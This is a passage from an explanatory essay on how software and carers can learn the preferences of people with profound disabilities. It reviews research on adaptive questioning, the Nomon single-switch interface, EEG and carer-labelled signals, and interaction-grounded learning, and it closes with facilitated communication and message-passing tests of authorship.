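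Choudhury and colleagues also found problems that matter more for people who can answer only a few questions. Without correction, the models settled too soon on a few hypotheses and sometimes suggested ones that contradicted earlier answers. The researchers therefore had the software discard any hypothesis that made an earlier answer too unlikely. This is reasonable when answers are nearly always right. But someone who answers correctly 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of getting ten answers in a row right, so a strict filter would usually discard the correct hypothesis. For that person, it is safer to lower a hypothesis's probability than to delete it.

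*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive reduction in the number of questions needed. It used the World Values Survey, a large questionnaire on subjects such as religion, politics and ethics. The system chose which questions to ask each person and predicted that person's answers to others. On average, it stopped after about eight of the 131 available questions and kept 94% of the improvement in accuracy that came from using all the answers. The first question alone provided 44% of that improvement, and the first two provided 70%.

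It could learn so much from eight answers because it already had the answers of 3,956 other people in the United States and Britain. If people who call religion important tend to agree about many other things, one answer about religion helps predict the rest. No comparable survey covers what people with profound disabilities like, and Suzan's taste in music may have little to do with other people's.

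Asking fewer questions also worked less well on another questionnaire, where the system asked a quarter of the available questions and kept only 63% of the improvement. For people who held the majority view on that questionnaire, personalising the model's predictions with their other answers made the predictions 3.7 percentage points less accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest asking more questions of people whose answers don't fit the usual patterns. That seems right, though it would mean asking more questions of some people with disabilities who can answer very few.

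### Knowing when to stop

Answering questions takes time and effort, and tired people make more mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that even ordinary survey respondents answer less carefully as a questionnaire goes on. If Ines's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% over an afternoon, her last answers carry less than a quarter as much information as her first, so it makes sense to begin with the questions that matter most.

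Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the expected information. The system stops when no question's expected information exceeds its penalty. For a person who tires quickly, a programmer could make the penalty rise with every question.

But information isn't valuable in itself. Ten more answers might pin down exactly how much Ines likes fresh air without affecting whether her carer should open the window. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the point formally. If an answer changes neither what a system believes, nor what it has permission to do, nor how good its possible actions are, it has no positive information value. (People may still like being asked, of course.)

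*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) measures the value of a question by how much the answer is expected to improve the final choice. Under a related test from *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), the system should stop if even a perfect answer would not justify asking the question.

Suppose each question takes Ines one point of effort, and getting the window wrong would reduce her comfort by ten points. After one yes at 80% accuracy, the carer has a 20% chance of being wrong, so a perfect answer would save two points on average, and another question might be worthwhile. After two yeses, the chance of being wrong is 6%. A perfect answer would then save only 0.6 points, less than the effort of answering, so the carer should open the window and let her rest. If a mistake would reduce her comfort by 200 points, a perfect answer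 would save about three points even after three yeses, and the carer might reasonably ask again.

Systems often look only one question ahead because planning a whole conversation takes far more computation, but this can make them stop too soon. After Ines's first yes, a no would only bring the odds back to even. No single answer could make leaving the window shut better than opening it, so a system that looked one question ahead would stop asking. But two noes in a row would make it better to leave the window shut. If a mistake lost her 20 points, asking up to two more questions would gain Ines an average of 1.9 points of comfort for 1.3 points of effort.

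All these calculations need a realistic estimate of how often the answers are correct. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) weighs the number of questions a user must answer against how close the result comes to what the user wants, but it assumes that the answers are correct. A system that assumed the same about Ines would stop after her first yes, no matter how often her answers are wrong.

### Nomon, an interface that expects mistakes

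Many people with severe motor impairments use a computer with a single switch. The usual method, row-column scanning, works like the nurse's search of Mary's board. The rows of a grid light up in turn, and the user clicks at the right row and then at the right column. A badly timed click selects the wrong row. *A Usability Study of Nomon* (Bonaker, Nel and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which 15% of scans contained a timing error even after researchers had adjusted the settings for each user.

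Broderick and MacKay (2009), in *Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch*, introduced an alternative called Nomon, which treats each click as uncertain evidence. It displays a small clock beside every option. All the hands turn at the same speed but point in different directions, and the user clicks whenever the hand on the chosen option's clock passes noon. Each selection works like this:

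1. The software gives each option a prior probability. When someone is writing, likely letters and words start higher.
2. The user clicks, and the software checks where every hand was at that moment.
3. It updates the probability of each option by Bayes' rule, using what it has learned about how early or late this user tends to click.
4. If one option is more than 99 times as probable as the next, the software selects it.
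5. Otherwise, it moves the hands to make the next click as informative as it can, and waits.

Suppose a woman wants tea, and the only likely alternative is coffee. Each of her clicks is eight times as likely if she is aiming at the tea clock as if she is aiming at the coffee clock. If the odds start even, her clicks raise them to 8, 64 and then 512 to 1, so she needs three. If she orders tea three times as often as coffee, the odds start at 3 to 1 and reach 192 to 1 after two clicks. This prior saves her a click when she wants tea, and she still needs only three when she wants coffee.

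Someone with an unsteady hand needs more clicks than someone who clicks precisely, but neither has to click perfectly. A user who always clicks a little late isn't at a disadvantage, because the software learns the delay. Broderick and MacKay suggest a higher threshold for actions where a mistake would be serious. For example, deleting a letter could require odds of 99 to 1, and sending an email 999 to 1.

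The timing of a click can carry much more information than a yes or no. Broderick had over ten hours of practice and did not need a switch in daily life. She usually needed two clicks to choose from 30 options and three to choose from 401. Choosing from 401 equally likely options takes 8.6 bits, or almost three bits a click. In 1,714 selections she used "undo" only three times.

Sixteen beginners without motor difficulties wrote 35% faster with Nomon than with scanning (5.8 words a minute against 4.3). In a harder test, reported in *A Performance Evaluation of Nomon*, Bonaker, Vertanen and colleagues (2022) gave 13 people without motor impairments a webcam switch that responded to head movements, which slowed their reactions to roughly those of regular switch users. After several weeks of practice, they typed 15% faster with Nomon than with scanning and selected pictures 36% faster. But each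 picture took 3.5 clicks with Nomon, compared with 2.2 with scanning.

The 2023 study tested seven people with motor impairments, whose conditions included cerebral palsy, muscular dystrophy and stroke. Two charities that support switch users advised the researchers to keep each testing period to ten minutes, because clicking can be exhausting. Four of the six people who selected pictures were faster with Nomon, and the other two were about equally fast with both methods. When typing, one person was faster with Nomon, two were faster with scanning, and three were about equally fast with both.

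Everyone needed more clicks to select pictures with Nomon, an average of 1.18 more per selection. Six of the seven still preferred it, perhaps partly because they spent less time waiting. One woman waited an average of 2.8 seconds between clicks with Nomon and 6.0 with scanning. The man who preferred scanning needed about four clicks per picture with Nomon and found that frustrating, though he also called the waiting in scanning "boring". Scanning is probably the right choice for somebody who finds each click painful or tiring, so a system should consider the effort of a click as well as the time it takes.

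Nomon also relies on users to correct it. It learns a person's timing from past selections, and counts a selection as correct if the user didn't undo it soon afterwards. That is reasonable if the user can see and fix mistakes, but otherwise the software will treat its own errors as examples of how that person clicks. Users must also understand what the clocks are for. The seven participants practised for about 90 minutes on average before they felt comfortable, and some found it confusing that the number of clicks kept changing.

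### Describing a preference in words

A person who can talk has a much quicker way to express a preference. Someone who says "slow down when you come up on my left" has told a robot what to change, how to change it and when. The robot could need dozens of comparisons to learn the same thing.

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) compared three ways for people to express preferences about an assistive robot. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis watched videos of a robot fetching things in a kitchen. The preferences covered how fast the robot should move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how far away it should stay. Each participant used all three methods, in varying order.

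| Method | Time | What the participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s on average | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations |
| Pairwise comparisons | Stopped at 30 min | Completed about 41 of 153 comparisons |
| Spoken or typed feedback | 6 min 16 s on average | Said or wrote what they thought, in 4 to 226 words |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also rated the comparisons worse than free feedback on every workload scale: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Free feedback took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants found it less mentally and physically demanding and felt they did better at it. On average, they rated free feedback slightly higher than the questionnaire for effort and frustration, which Shankar and colleagues attributed to one person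 who had just finished the comparisons and was worn out. Without that person, free feedback scored lower on both.

A language model then turned each person's comments into rules for the robot. Three occupational therapists rated the model's reasoning and the finished rules on five-point scales, without knowing each other's scores. All three ratings were within a point of each other on 93% of the items about the reasoning and 90% of those about the rules. These percentages measure only how well the therapists agreed, but Shankar and colleagues also report that the therapists found the rules safe and faithful to what people had asked for. The therapists' criticisms were fairly minor. For example, the model sometimes misused clinical terms, and the rules had no way to reduce the announcements as a person got used to the robot.

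The participants also thought that the rules suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot, but they reviewed the rules without seeing the robot follow them. The study shows that free feedback is less tiring than exhaustive comparisons. It doesn't show that free feedback is more accurate, because nobody compared these rules with ones learned from the other two methods. The comparisons were also easy to beat, because the researchers set out to ask about every pair. They argue that even a system that selects the most informative pairs would ask too much of these users, but they didn't test one.

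The participants had severe physical disabilities. On a standard scale of independence, they averaged 48 out of 91 for motor skills but 13.5 out of 14 for communication. To take part, they had to be proficient in English and have at least a high school diploma or its equivalent. All of them could speak or type. Giving feedback in their own words takes people like them little effort because they already have language, and the model only has to interpret it. A man who can only look towards one of two objects can't explain that the robot frightened him. He would still need the comparisons, and answering 41 of them could take him weeks.

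## Can a machine learn what a person's own signals mean?

People who can't reliably reach for an object or press a switch on purpose may still frown, hum or turn away, and sensors can record their heart rate and brain activity. Software might learn which of these signals go with liking something, but it needs examples. Machine-learning researchers usually label each example with the answer the software should learn to give. A user who can talk can provide the labels, but for a child like Suzan, the people around her have to provide them, or the software has to learn without them.

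### Labels from the users themselves

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained software to tell from brain activity whether someone was satisfied with a picture. Ten healthy adults wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In each of 130 trials, they read a description for five seconds, looked at an AI-generated picture of it for three, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then rated the picture again, and the researchers discarded the trial if the two ratings differed.

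The best decoder agreed with the ratings about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the user only had to look at the pictures. By the formula for yes-or-no answers, that accuracy gives about 0.29 bits of information per picture.

The researchers then used the decoder to decide when a picture needed more work:

1. An image generator makes a picture from a description.
2. The user looks at it, and the decoder estimates the probability that they are satisfied.
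3. If the probability is at least 50%, the system keeps the picture.
4. Otherwise, a second AI model compares the picture with the description and rewrites the instructions to fix what is wrong. The generator tries again, up to five times.

Five people judged the results. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, they were satisfied with 65% of the first pictures and 92% of the final ones. With an older generator, Stable Diffusion XL, satisfaction rose from 3% to 28%.

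The brain signals may have contributed little to this improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared the final pictures only with the first ones, not with pictures revised without the decoder. The decoder affects only whether the system revises a picture. The second model works out what to change, and it could do that without brain signals. The researchers take the steady improvement over five rounds as evidence that the brain signals were guiding the process, but we would also expect steady improvement from a model that keeps correcting its own mistakes.

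The decoder's errors matter too. Suppose 65 of 100 first pictures are good, and the decoder correctly classifies 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. It will accept 52 good pictures and 7 bad ones, and send back 13 good pictures and 28 bad ones. Unlike someone who can press a button, a user who depends on the decoder can't reject the 7 bad pictures it accepts.

Zhang and colleagues hope to help people with ALS, but nobody with ALS took part, and the method depends on things that some of them can't do, such as pressing a button. The decoder analysed the two seconds that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press. Without a press, the software can't identify which two seconds to analyse. It could count from when the picture appears, but people take different amounts of time to decide.

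The researchers also report that the decoder still performs poorly for a new user without calibration, so each user would probably have to label some pictures first. A man who can blink yes and no could do that, and the decoder might later reduce how much he has to blink. He couldn't train it once he had lost the ability to signal yes and no. If he had trained it earlier in his illness, someone would have to check whether it still worked.

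It is also unclear how much the decoder learned about liking. Many of the descriptions tested the generator's accuracy. One asked for seven ice cubes and three coins, so a user could be dissatisfied with a picture just because it showed six ice cubes. The decoder may partly have learned to detect a mismatch between words and picture. It probably wasn't just detecting that a finger was about to move, because its accuracy peaked one to two seconds before the press, and removing the electrodes over the brain's movement areas made the least difference. The researchers also discarded inconsistent ratings, which removed the cases where people were undecided, and these are probably harder to decode.

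### Brain responses to a mistake

Other researchers look for a more specific signal called an error-related potential, a characteristic change in brain activity that typically occurs when people make a mistake or see one. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes it as a dip in voltage 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event, followed by a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

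An error response in the user's brain can serve as negative feedback in reinforcement learning, where software tries different actions and gradually favours the ones that earn a reward. If the response appears just after an action, the software can lower the reward for that action. The user doesn't have to press or say anything.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) had five people watch software play three simple games, making one move every 1.5 seconds: moving a cursor to a target, catching a falling egg and finding a way through a maze. A decoder of their brain signals trained on one game also worked on another, and the extra feedback made the software learn 2.25 times as fast. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) extended the approach to a seven-jointed robot arm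 reaching past obstacles. The arm learned faster with the feedback, but the improvement in its success rate depended on how heavily the researchers weighted the brain signals.

In the cursor game, the labels are easy to get because moving away from the target is clearly a mistake. But this only works if the person watching understands the game and wants the software to win. That may be true of a paralysed engineer, but researchers can't be sure that Suzan would regard any particular action as a mistake, so they couldn't collect the labelled examples. A person may also notice a mistake without minding it, so researchers couldn't reliably infer preferences from these responses even if they decoded them perfectly.

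The decoded responses are also uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticises earlier systems for reducing them to "error" or "no error", which discards information about how likely an error is. A response decoded with 55% confidence should count for much less than one decoded with 95% confidence, just as Nomon gives less weight to a badly timed click. According to the paper, many of these systems also have to be recalibrated for each user or adjusted during use.

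An error response is involuntary, so it takes no effort, but a person also can't hold it back or correct it. A man might react to the sudden movement of a feeding robot and still want the robot to feed him. If he can blink, his blink should override the decoder's output. Zhang and colleagues call for informed consent and safeguards against decoding people's private states without permission. Those protections are hardest to provide for people who can't understand what the cap is for.

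### Labels from carers

The EU-funded research project INSENSION aimed to recognise the signals of people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities and act on them, for example by turning on a heater when someone was cold. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports in *Periodic Reporting for period 2* that these people can often communicate only with a few carers who know them well, which makes changing carers very hard. Learning one person's signals at home can take three months, according to CORDIS's *Increasing independence and a voice for the profoundly disabled*.

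*Multiple knowledge categorising behavioural states and communication attempts* (Cigale and Luštrek, 2019) describes the project's early work with six people. Carers filled in long questionnaires about each person's signals. Annotators then watched recordings and marked every facial expression, gesture and sound, along with the periods when the person seemed to feel pleasure or displeasure. The researchers treated all other periods as neutral.

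They decided against one model for everybody because the same signal can mean different things. Raised corners of the mouth can signal pain, and one person may clap both when happy and when sad. Cavadini and colleagues give another reason to be wary of general models. They compared the looking patterns of their nine participants with those of 32 typically developing children, aged just under two on average, and found few similarities.

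A model for one person has very little to learn from. Cigale and Luštrek had fewer than ten examples of each state per person, so they tried two simple methods. One looks for signals that occur during pleasure and never at other times, and adds any that the carers have listed as signs of pleasure. The other gives each signal a score based on this difference:

share of pleasure periods with the signal − share of displeasure periods with the signal

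Suppose a man claps in six of his eight periods of pleasure and one of his five periods of displeasure. The difference is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, so clapping counts as evidence of pleasure. The first method ignores clapping because he clapped once during displeasure, unless a carer has vouched for the signal. That method still did better overall on these small datasets. Cigale and Luštrek expect it to become less useful as recordings accumulate, presumably because nearly every signal will eventually occur at least once in a state it doesn't usually accompany.

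The project also tried using heartbeats as a signal. In *Mental State Estimation of People with PIMD using Physiological Signals*, Slapničar, Dovgan and colleagues recorded the pulse of two people with a wristband and trained software to classify 30-second periods as pleasure, displeasure or neutral. An earlier study they cite gave some reason to expect this to work, because it found that heart rate and skin temperature were related to positive and negative emotion in the same way in people with and without disabilities.

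The best of six algorithms agreed with the carers' labels 62% of the time. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 52%. For attempts to communicate, which carers had labelled as protests, comments or demands, the corresponding figures were 48% and 45%.

Even the ten-point gain is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the algorithms' settings using the same recordings on which they tested them. They also excluded the 145 of 417 periods in which the annotators were unsure or recognised none of the states. That was reasonable for training, but a system used at home would have to deal with those periods too. The researchers also tried a camera that detects the pulse from changes in skin colour, which would spare people the wristband, but they had only 12 usable periods to test it on.

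In a larger study from Japan, *Machine learning-based classification of the movements of children*, Herbuela, Karita and colleagues (2022) recorded 20 children aged 8 to 16 with profound or severe disabilities for a total of 30 hours at school. Caregivers interpreted the children's behaviour, and the researchers broke that behaviour down into 676 movements, such as pointing, gazing and vocalising. Four raters sorted the interpretations into categories. When they disagreed too much, they discussed the cases until they agreed well enough.

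The best classifier was correct about 76% of the time when there were only two categories. "Action" meant that the child's behaviour led the caregiver to do something, and "response" meant that the caregiver didn't need to do anything. That distinction could help a new member of staff decide when to act, but it doesn't show whether the child likes or dislikes something. With seven categories, which included interest, refusal and selecting, average accuracy was at most 47%. The software tended to misclassify selecting as interest.

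Herbuela and colleagues also gave the software the time, the place and the weather, which raised average accuracy with two categories from 62% to 72%. Context is often informative, since a child who points at lunchtime may well want food. But air pressure and the day of the month were among the most useful inputs, and it is hard to see what they reveal about a gesture. Each child took part in only 1 to 15 sessions. If the training and test data both included movements from the same session, the date and air pressure could have helped the software identify the session, and therefore the child and activity. Testing the software on days left out of the training data would show whether this happened.

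### When the label is a guess

Cigale and Luštrek admit that there is no way to know what the people in their recordings were experiencing. The accuracy figures in these studies therefore measure how often the software's output matches the judgments of the people who provided the labels.

Suppose a carer labels 100 moments as pleasure or displeasure and labels 80 of them correctly. Software that agrees with the carer on 76 of the 100 would score 76%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 96%. At best, it agrees with 76 of the carer's 80 correct labels and disagrees with all 20 wrong ones, which makes it right 96 times, more often than the carer. At worst, it repeats all 20 of the carer's mistakes and agrees with only 56 of the correct labels.

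The lower end is a serious possibility, because the same things can mislead both carers and the software. If a carer mistakes a grimace of pain for a smile and labels it "pleasure", the software will learn the same mistake. More recordings with the same carer would only make the software repeat the mistake more consistently. If the carer's errors were random, the software would have no pattern to copy and might well average them out.

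A copy of one carer's judgement can still be valuable. If a mother has spent ten years learning her son's signals, a night nurse would be much better off with an imperfect copy of her knowledge than with none, and software can monitor him all night. But the nurse should know that the software's output is what the mother would probably think, and the mother shouldn't treat that output as a second opinion.

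Some labels can come from what a person does, without anyone having to interpret his face. In the earlier example, Tom took the music every time and threw the hand cream across the room. A camera could record his face and voice as he accepts or rejects an item, and software could look for differences between the two reactions. The researchers could then test the software on new items by having it predict what Tom will choose before he reaches. The blind man who used a switch to choose between vibration and music could provide labels in the same way.

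This would be most useful to people who can choose on good days but are too tired to choose on others. It requires at least one form of choice that observers already trust, because otherwise the software has only the signals to learn from.

### Why yes and no can trade places

Suppose a man makes two sounds, a hum and a click. He hums when a device plays music and clicks when it starts a massage. Either a hum means yes and a click means no, so he likes the music but not the massage, or the reverse is true. Both explanations fit perfectly, and still would after a thousand repetitions.

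A machine can sometimes use the structure of the task to choose between possible meanings of a person's signals. *The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) demonstrates this with a vault that opens with a four-digit code. For each digit, the screen colours some numbers yellow and the others grey, and the user presses a button to report the colour of the number they have in mind. The buttons are unmarked and the user decides privately which ones mean yellow, so the vault has to work out both the number and what the buttons mean.

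Here is a simplified version with four numbers and two buttons, one for each colour. The user is thinking of 3.

| Round | Yellow numbers | Button pressed | What it means if the number is 2 | What it means if the number is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | Left | Left is grey | Left is yellow |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | Right | Right is yellow | Right is grey |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | Left | Left is yellow | Left is yellow |

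After two rounds, the vault can rule out 1 and 4, because both buttons would have to mean the same colour. The numbers 2 and 3 both still fit, but with opposite meanings for the buttons. In the third round, 2 and 3 are both yellow, so the left button, which the user presses, must mean yellow. If the number were 2, the left button would have meant grey in the first round, so the number must be 3.

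For each possible number, Grizou's software labels all the presses as if that number were correct. It then picks the number that gives the most consistent labels. The method also works when users click anywhere on a screen, and Grizou planned to show it with spoken words in any language. The paper is a demonstration and reports no error rates.

Preferences are harder to decode than a number, because the user of the vault has exactly one number in mind, while the man who hums may like everything the device does, or nothing. Any set of likes and dislikes has an opposite that fits his signals just as well if the meanings of the hum and the click are swapped. The vault's third round worked because 2 and 3 required the same answer. Similarly, one dependable fact about the man's likes or dislikes, such as that he hates having his face washed, could be enough to work out what the hum and the click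 mean.

In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020), a robot also relied on outside information to learn what a teacher's gestures meant while it learned a task. The teacher could point left or right without first explaining the gestures. The robot could learn them because it already had either a reward built into the task or a teacher who told it whether each action was right or wrong.

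### Learning from a reward nobody reports

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, found conditions under which software can do without even that. The software observes a situation, takes an action and receives a signal in return, such as a gesture or an EEG recording. Nobody ever says whether the action was right. Xie and colleagues prove that the software can still learn to act well if it has enough data and three assumptions hold:

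- The signal carries some information about whether the action was right.
- Once we know whether the action was right, the signal doesn't depend on which action it was or on the situation.
- Random actions are usually wrong.

The last assumption lets the software tell which signal means yes and which means no. Suppose a woman has a device that can do ten things, such as turn on a lamp, a fan or the radio. At any moment she wants exactly one of them, and the software can predict which from the time of day and what is going on around her. She hums when the device gets it right and clicks when it gets it wrong, but the software doesn't know what either sound means.

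At first, the device acts at random and is right one time in ten, so it receives hums 10% of the time and clicks 90% of the time. If the software treats hums as approval, it can learn to do what she wants and raise the approval rate from 10% to 100%, a gain of 0.9. If it treats clicks as approval, it can learn to do the wrong thing every time and raise the rate from 90% to 100%, a gain of only 0.1. It correctly chooses to treat hums as approval because that interpretation gives the larger gain.

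Xie and colleagues express the gain as a product:

gain = (V − V₀) × D

V is how often the software's actions are right, and V₀ is how often random actions are right. D is the average score the software gives her signals after right actions minus the average after wrong ones, where 1 means approval and 0 means disapproval. The gain is (V − V₀) × D. With the correct reading, it is (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. With the swapped reading, both factors are negative, and the gain is (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The software can't observe V or D, but it can measure the gain by comparing her signals after its chosen actions with her signals after random ones.

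In this example, the software could also have guessed that the rarer sound was approval, but Xie and colleagues show that counting how often each signal occurs isn't enough in general. If someone has ten signals, one for success and nine for failure, and random actions produce each of them 10% of the time, counting can't identify the one that means success. But the software can raise that signal from 10% to 100% by always succeeding, whereas always failing raises each of the others only to about 11%.

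The same calculation shows when the method fails.

| Share of random actions that the person welcomes | Gain with the correct reading | Gain with yes and no swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.7 |

With only two options, one right and one wrong, random actions are right half the time, so the software can't tell which reading of the person's signals is correct. If the person welcomes most of what the device does, the software confidently picks the wrong reading and then learns to do whatever she dislikes.

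This could easily happen with a well-meaning carer. Staff usually fill a preference assessment with things the person might enjoy, and they would probably set up a device in the same way. Someone who likes seven of the device's ten functions would violate the third assumption. The software can't detect this from the hums and clicks, because a person who likes most things and hums for yes produces the same signals as one who dislikes most things and hums for no. Somebody has to know roughly how often random actions would be welcome, or add enough neutral or mildly unwelcome actions that most are not welcome. Adding unwelcome actions is hard to justify, because it means deliberately annoying a person who can't complain.

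Xie and colleagues suggest that the method could help locked-in patients, but they tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. The software guessed what each digit was, then received a picture of a 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong. It was not told which of the two meant success. It learned to recognise 82% of the digits, compared with 86% when it was told whether each guess was right and 91% when it was given the correct answers.

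That is impressive for software with no labels, but it had 60,000 examples. A version that learned as it went began with 4,000 random guesses. If a device made 4,000 random attempts to please someone and was right one time in ten, it would do 3,600 things the person didn't want. At 30 seconds each, all 4,000 attempts would take about 33 hours.

### Learning from corrections

Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, used a much easier signal. Their system helps people type by gaze, handwriting or a brain implant, and it treats a backspace as a sign that it chose the wrong word or letter. It works in a loop:

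1. The user looks at a word, and the existing interface estimates the probability of each option.
2. X2T multiplies each probability by its own estimate of the chance that the user won't delete that option.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to one, and picks an option with those probabilities.
4. It records whether the user deletes the choice, and updates its estimates.

Suppose the interface estimates a 60% chance that a man is looking at "water" and a 40% chance that he is looking at "window". X2T has learned that when his eyes look like this, he deletes "water" 70% of the time and "window" 10% of the time. Multiplying each estimate by the chance that he keeps the word gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for "water" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "window", so "window" is now twice as likely.

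Twelve people tested X2T with an ordinary webcam, choosing between eight buttons by looking at them. X2T was more accurate than the existing interface for ten of them. The existing interface became less accurate during the session, possibly because people moved their heads or the light changed, while X2T adapted. The users also adapted to X2T by looking at the buttons in ways that suited it.

In a test on recorded handwriting, the system became very specific to each writer. For four writers picked at random, it recognised 46% to 99.5% of characters when trained on the same writer, but at most about 6% when trained on one of the others. One person also tried it with a brain implant. Over 300 selections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the existing interface on the same recordings. Some of that gain may have come from newer training data, since the existing interface was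 trained on older recordings and never picked the top button.

X2T doesn't solve the problem of the hum and the click, because the user needs a separate, dependable way to say "wrong", such as a button. Participants in the gaze study used theirs correctly 98.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest that software could eventually detect "wrong" from facial expressions or brain activity, but it would then need labels for those. But X2T is a good model for someone who has one reliable "no" and many less reliable signals, because the software can use the "no" to learn what the other signals mean.

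### When pain or tiredness changes the signal

All these methods work only if a signal keeps its meaning long enough to be learned. Suppose a woman groans at things she dislikes, but her arthritis also makes her groan in the evening. When she is comfortable, she groans after 10% of the things she likes and 60% of the things she dislikes, but when she is in pain, she groans after 80% of everything.

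She likes music and dislikes bright lights. If her carers turn on the lights in the morning and play music in the evening, she will groan after 60% of the lights and 80% of the music. Software that had correctly learned what a groan means would still rank the lights above the music. This breaks Xie and colleagues' second assumption, because her groans depend on the time of day as well as on whether the device got it right. They acknowledge that the assumption is also unrealistic for EEG, because each moment of a recording resembles the one before, and suggest removing such effects statistically before the software starts learning.

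Counterbalancing helps here too. If the music and the lights are each on equally often in the morning and the evening, she groans after 45% of the music and 70% of the lights. The pain halves the difference between the two rates, from 50 percentage points to 25, but the rates are now in the right order.

Tiredness causes a different error because it often produces no signal. Like Nomon, X2T counts a missing correction as approval, so a man who is too exhausted to press backspace will train it on its own mistakes. X2T could adjust to a moving head or fading light because the backspaces stayed reliable, but if his backspaces deteriorate along with his gaze, it has no reliable signal to learn from.

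The share of actions the woman welcomes can also change. She may enjoy most of what a device does on a good morning and almost none of it on a painful evening. The assumption that random actions are usually wrong could then hold in the evening and fail the next morning, so a system that kept relearning her signals might start reading her yes as no and her no as yes.

Carers could record pain, sleep, seizures and medication so the software can learn to interpret her signals differently in different states. But this divides a small number of examples into smaller groups. It may be more practical to begin each session with one thing she is known to like and one she is known to dislike. If she reacts to both in the same way, the software shouldn't learn anything from that session.

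Signals can also change because a person is learning. In the University of Geneva's *Eye tracking reveals untapped potential in individuals with multiple disabilities*, nine young people had a year of personalised eye-tracking training, with promising results for their ability to socialise. Software that learned their signals at the start of the year might misread them by the end.

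## When software helps produce a message, whose message is it?

A communication aid can help so much that the message is no longer the user's. The person credited with a message is its author only if the content came from them. A nurse who reads a patient's blinks, a decoder that turns brain signals into words and a language model that finishes a sentence can all add content. Human helpers have done this for decades without noticing, and researchers found a way to detect it that also works for software.

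### Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a facilitator holds a person's hand over a keyboard or printed letterboard and helps them point to letters. According to KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism*, the method came into use in the United States in the early 1990s for autistic people who could not speak. Its supporters believed these people had ordinary intelligence but couldn't control their bodies well enough to show it.

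A facilitator must constantly tell deliberate movements from tremors, and pull the finger back when it seems to slip. If the letters so far are T-H-I-R-S-T, the facilitator expects a Y, so a finger that drifts towards the U looks like a slip, and a small correction puts it on the Y. The correction feels like support, and the sensible word that results seems to confirm that the person meant it. Critics compare this to a Ouija board, where people can push the pointer while sincerely believing that they aren't.

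KFF Health News reports that the method led to many false accusations of sexual abuse, some of them against fathers or other people who doubted it.

### How a message-passing test works

A message-passing test checks whether someone can convey information that their helper doesn't have. A tester might show a man a picture of a key, show the helper a different picture or none, and ask the man to type what he saw.

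| The man sees | The facilitator sees | The typed word | Who probably wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Key | Key | Could be either |
| Key | Cup | Key | The man |
| Key | Cup | Cup | The facilitator |
| Key | Nothing | Key | The man |
| Key | Nothing | Nonsense | Unclear |

Everyday conversation is like the first row because the facilitator usually knows what the conversation is about. A pair can therefore type fluently for years without learning which of them is writing.

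The third row is the most revealing. Anxiety or not knowing the word for a key might make a man type nonsense, but neither would make him type the name of something that only the facilitator saw.

According to KFF Health News, dozens of experiments had shown within a few years that the facilitators were doing the spelling. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, likewise report that in blinded tests the messages were overwhelmingly the facilitator's. Their sources include an analysis of 11 cases and a 2018 systematic review, which found no new evidence that disabled people had written the messages. Several bodies advise against or prohibit the method, including the American Psychological Association, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the main international AAC society.

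*The Telepathy Tapes*, a popular podcast, featured something close to a message-passing test. The host showed one thing to an autistic person and another to their facilitator, and the autistic person, with the facilitator present, typed what the facilitator had seen. We would expect this result if the facilitator was choosing the letters, but the podcast treated it as evidence of telepathy.

### Letterboards without hand-holding

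In later methods, the helper no longer holds the other person's hand. Soma Mukhopadhyay, the mother of an autistic boy, brought the Rapid Prompting Method to the United States in 2001, and the speech pathologist Elizabeth Vosseller later launched a nearly identical method called Spelling to Communicate. In both, the helper holds up a letterboard and gives prompts while the other person, often called a speller, points to letters.

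Even when the person spelling looks independent, a helper who holds the letterboard can influence the message by moving the board slightly, prompting at the right moment or deciding which touches count. A reporter for KFF Health News watched 17-year-old Noah Simmons go climbing and then spell "Im going to crush it again!" on a laminated alphabet that his mother held. He seemed to be in control, but he often got lost and signalled that he needed help when she stopped prompting him or holding the board. She acknowledges that whoever holds the board could be steering the words, but says he can type independently for short periods. Those periods would be a good place to look for messages that are certainly his.

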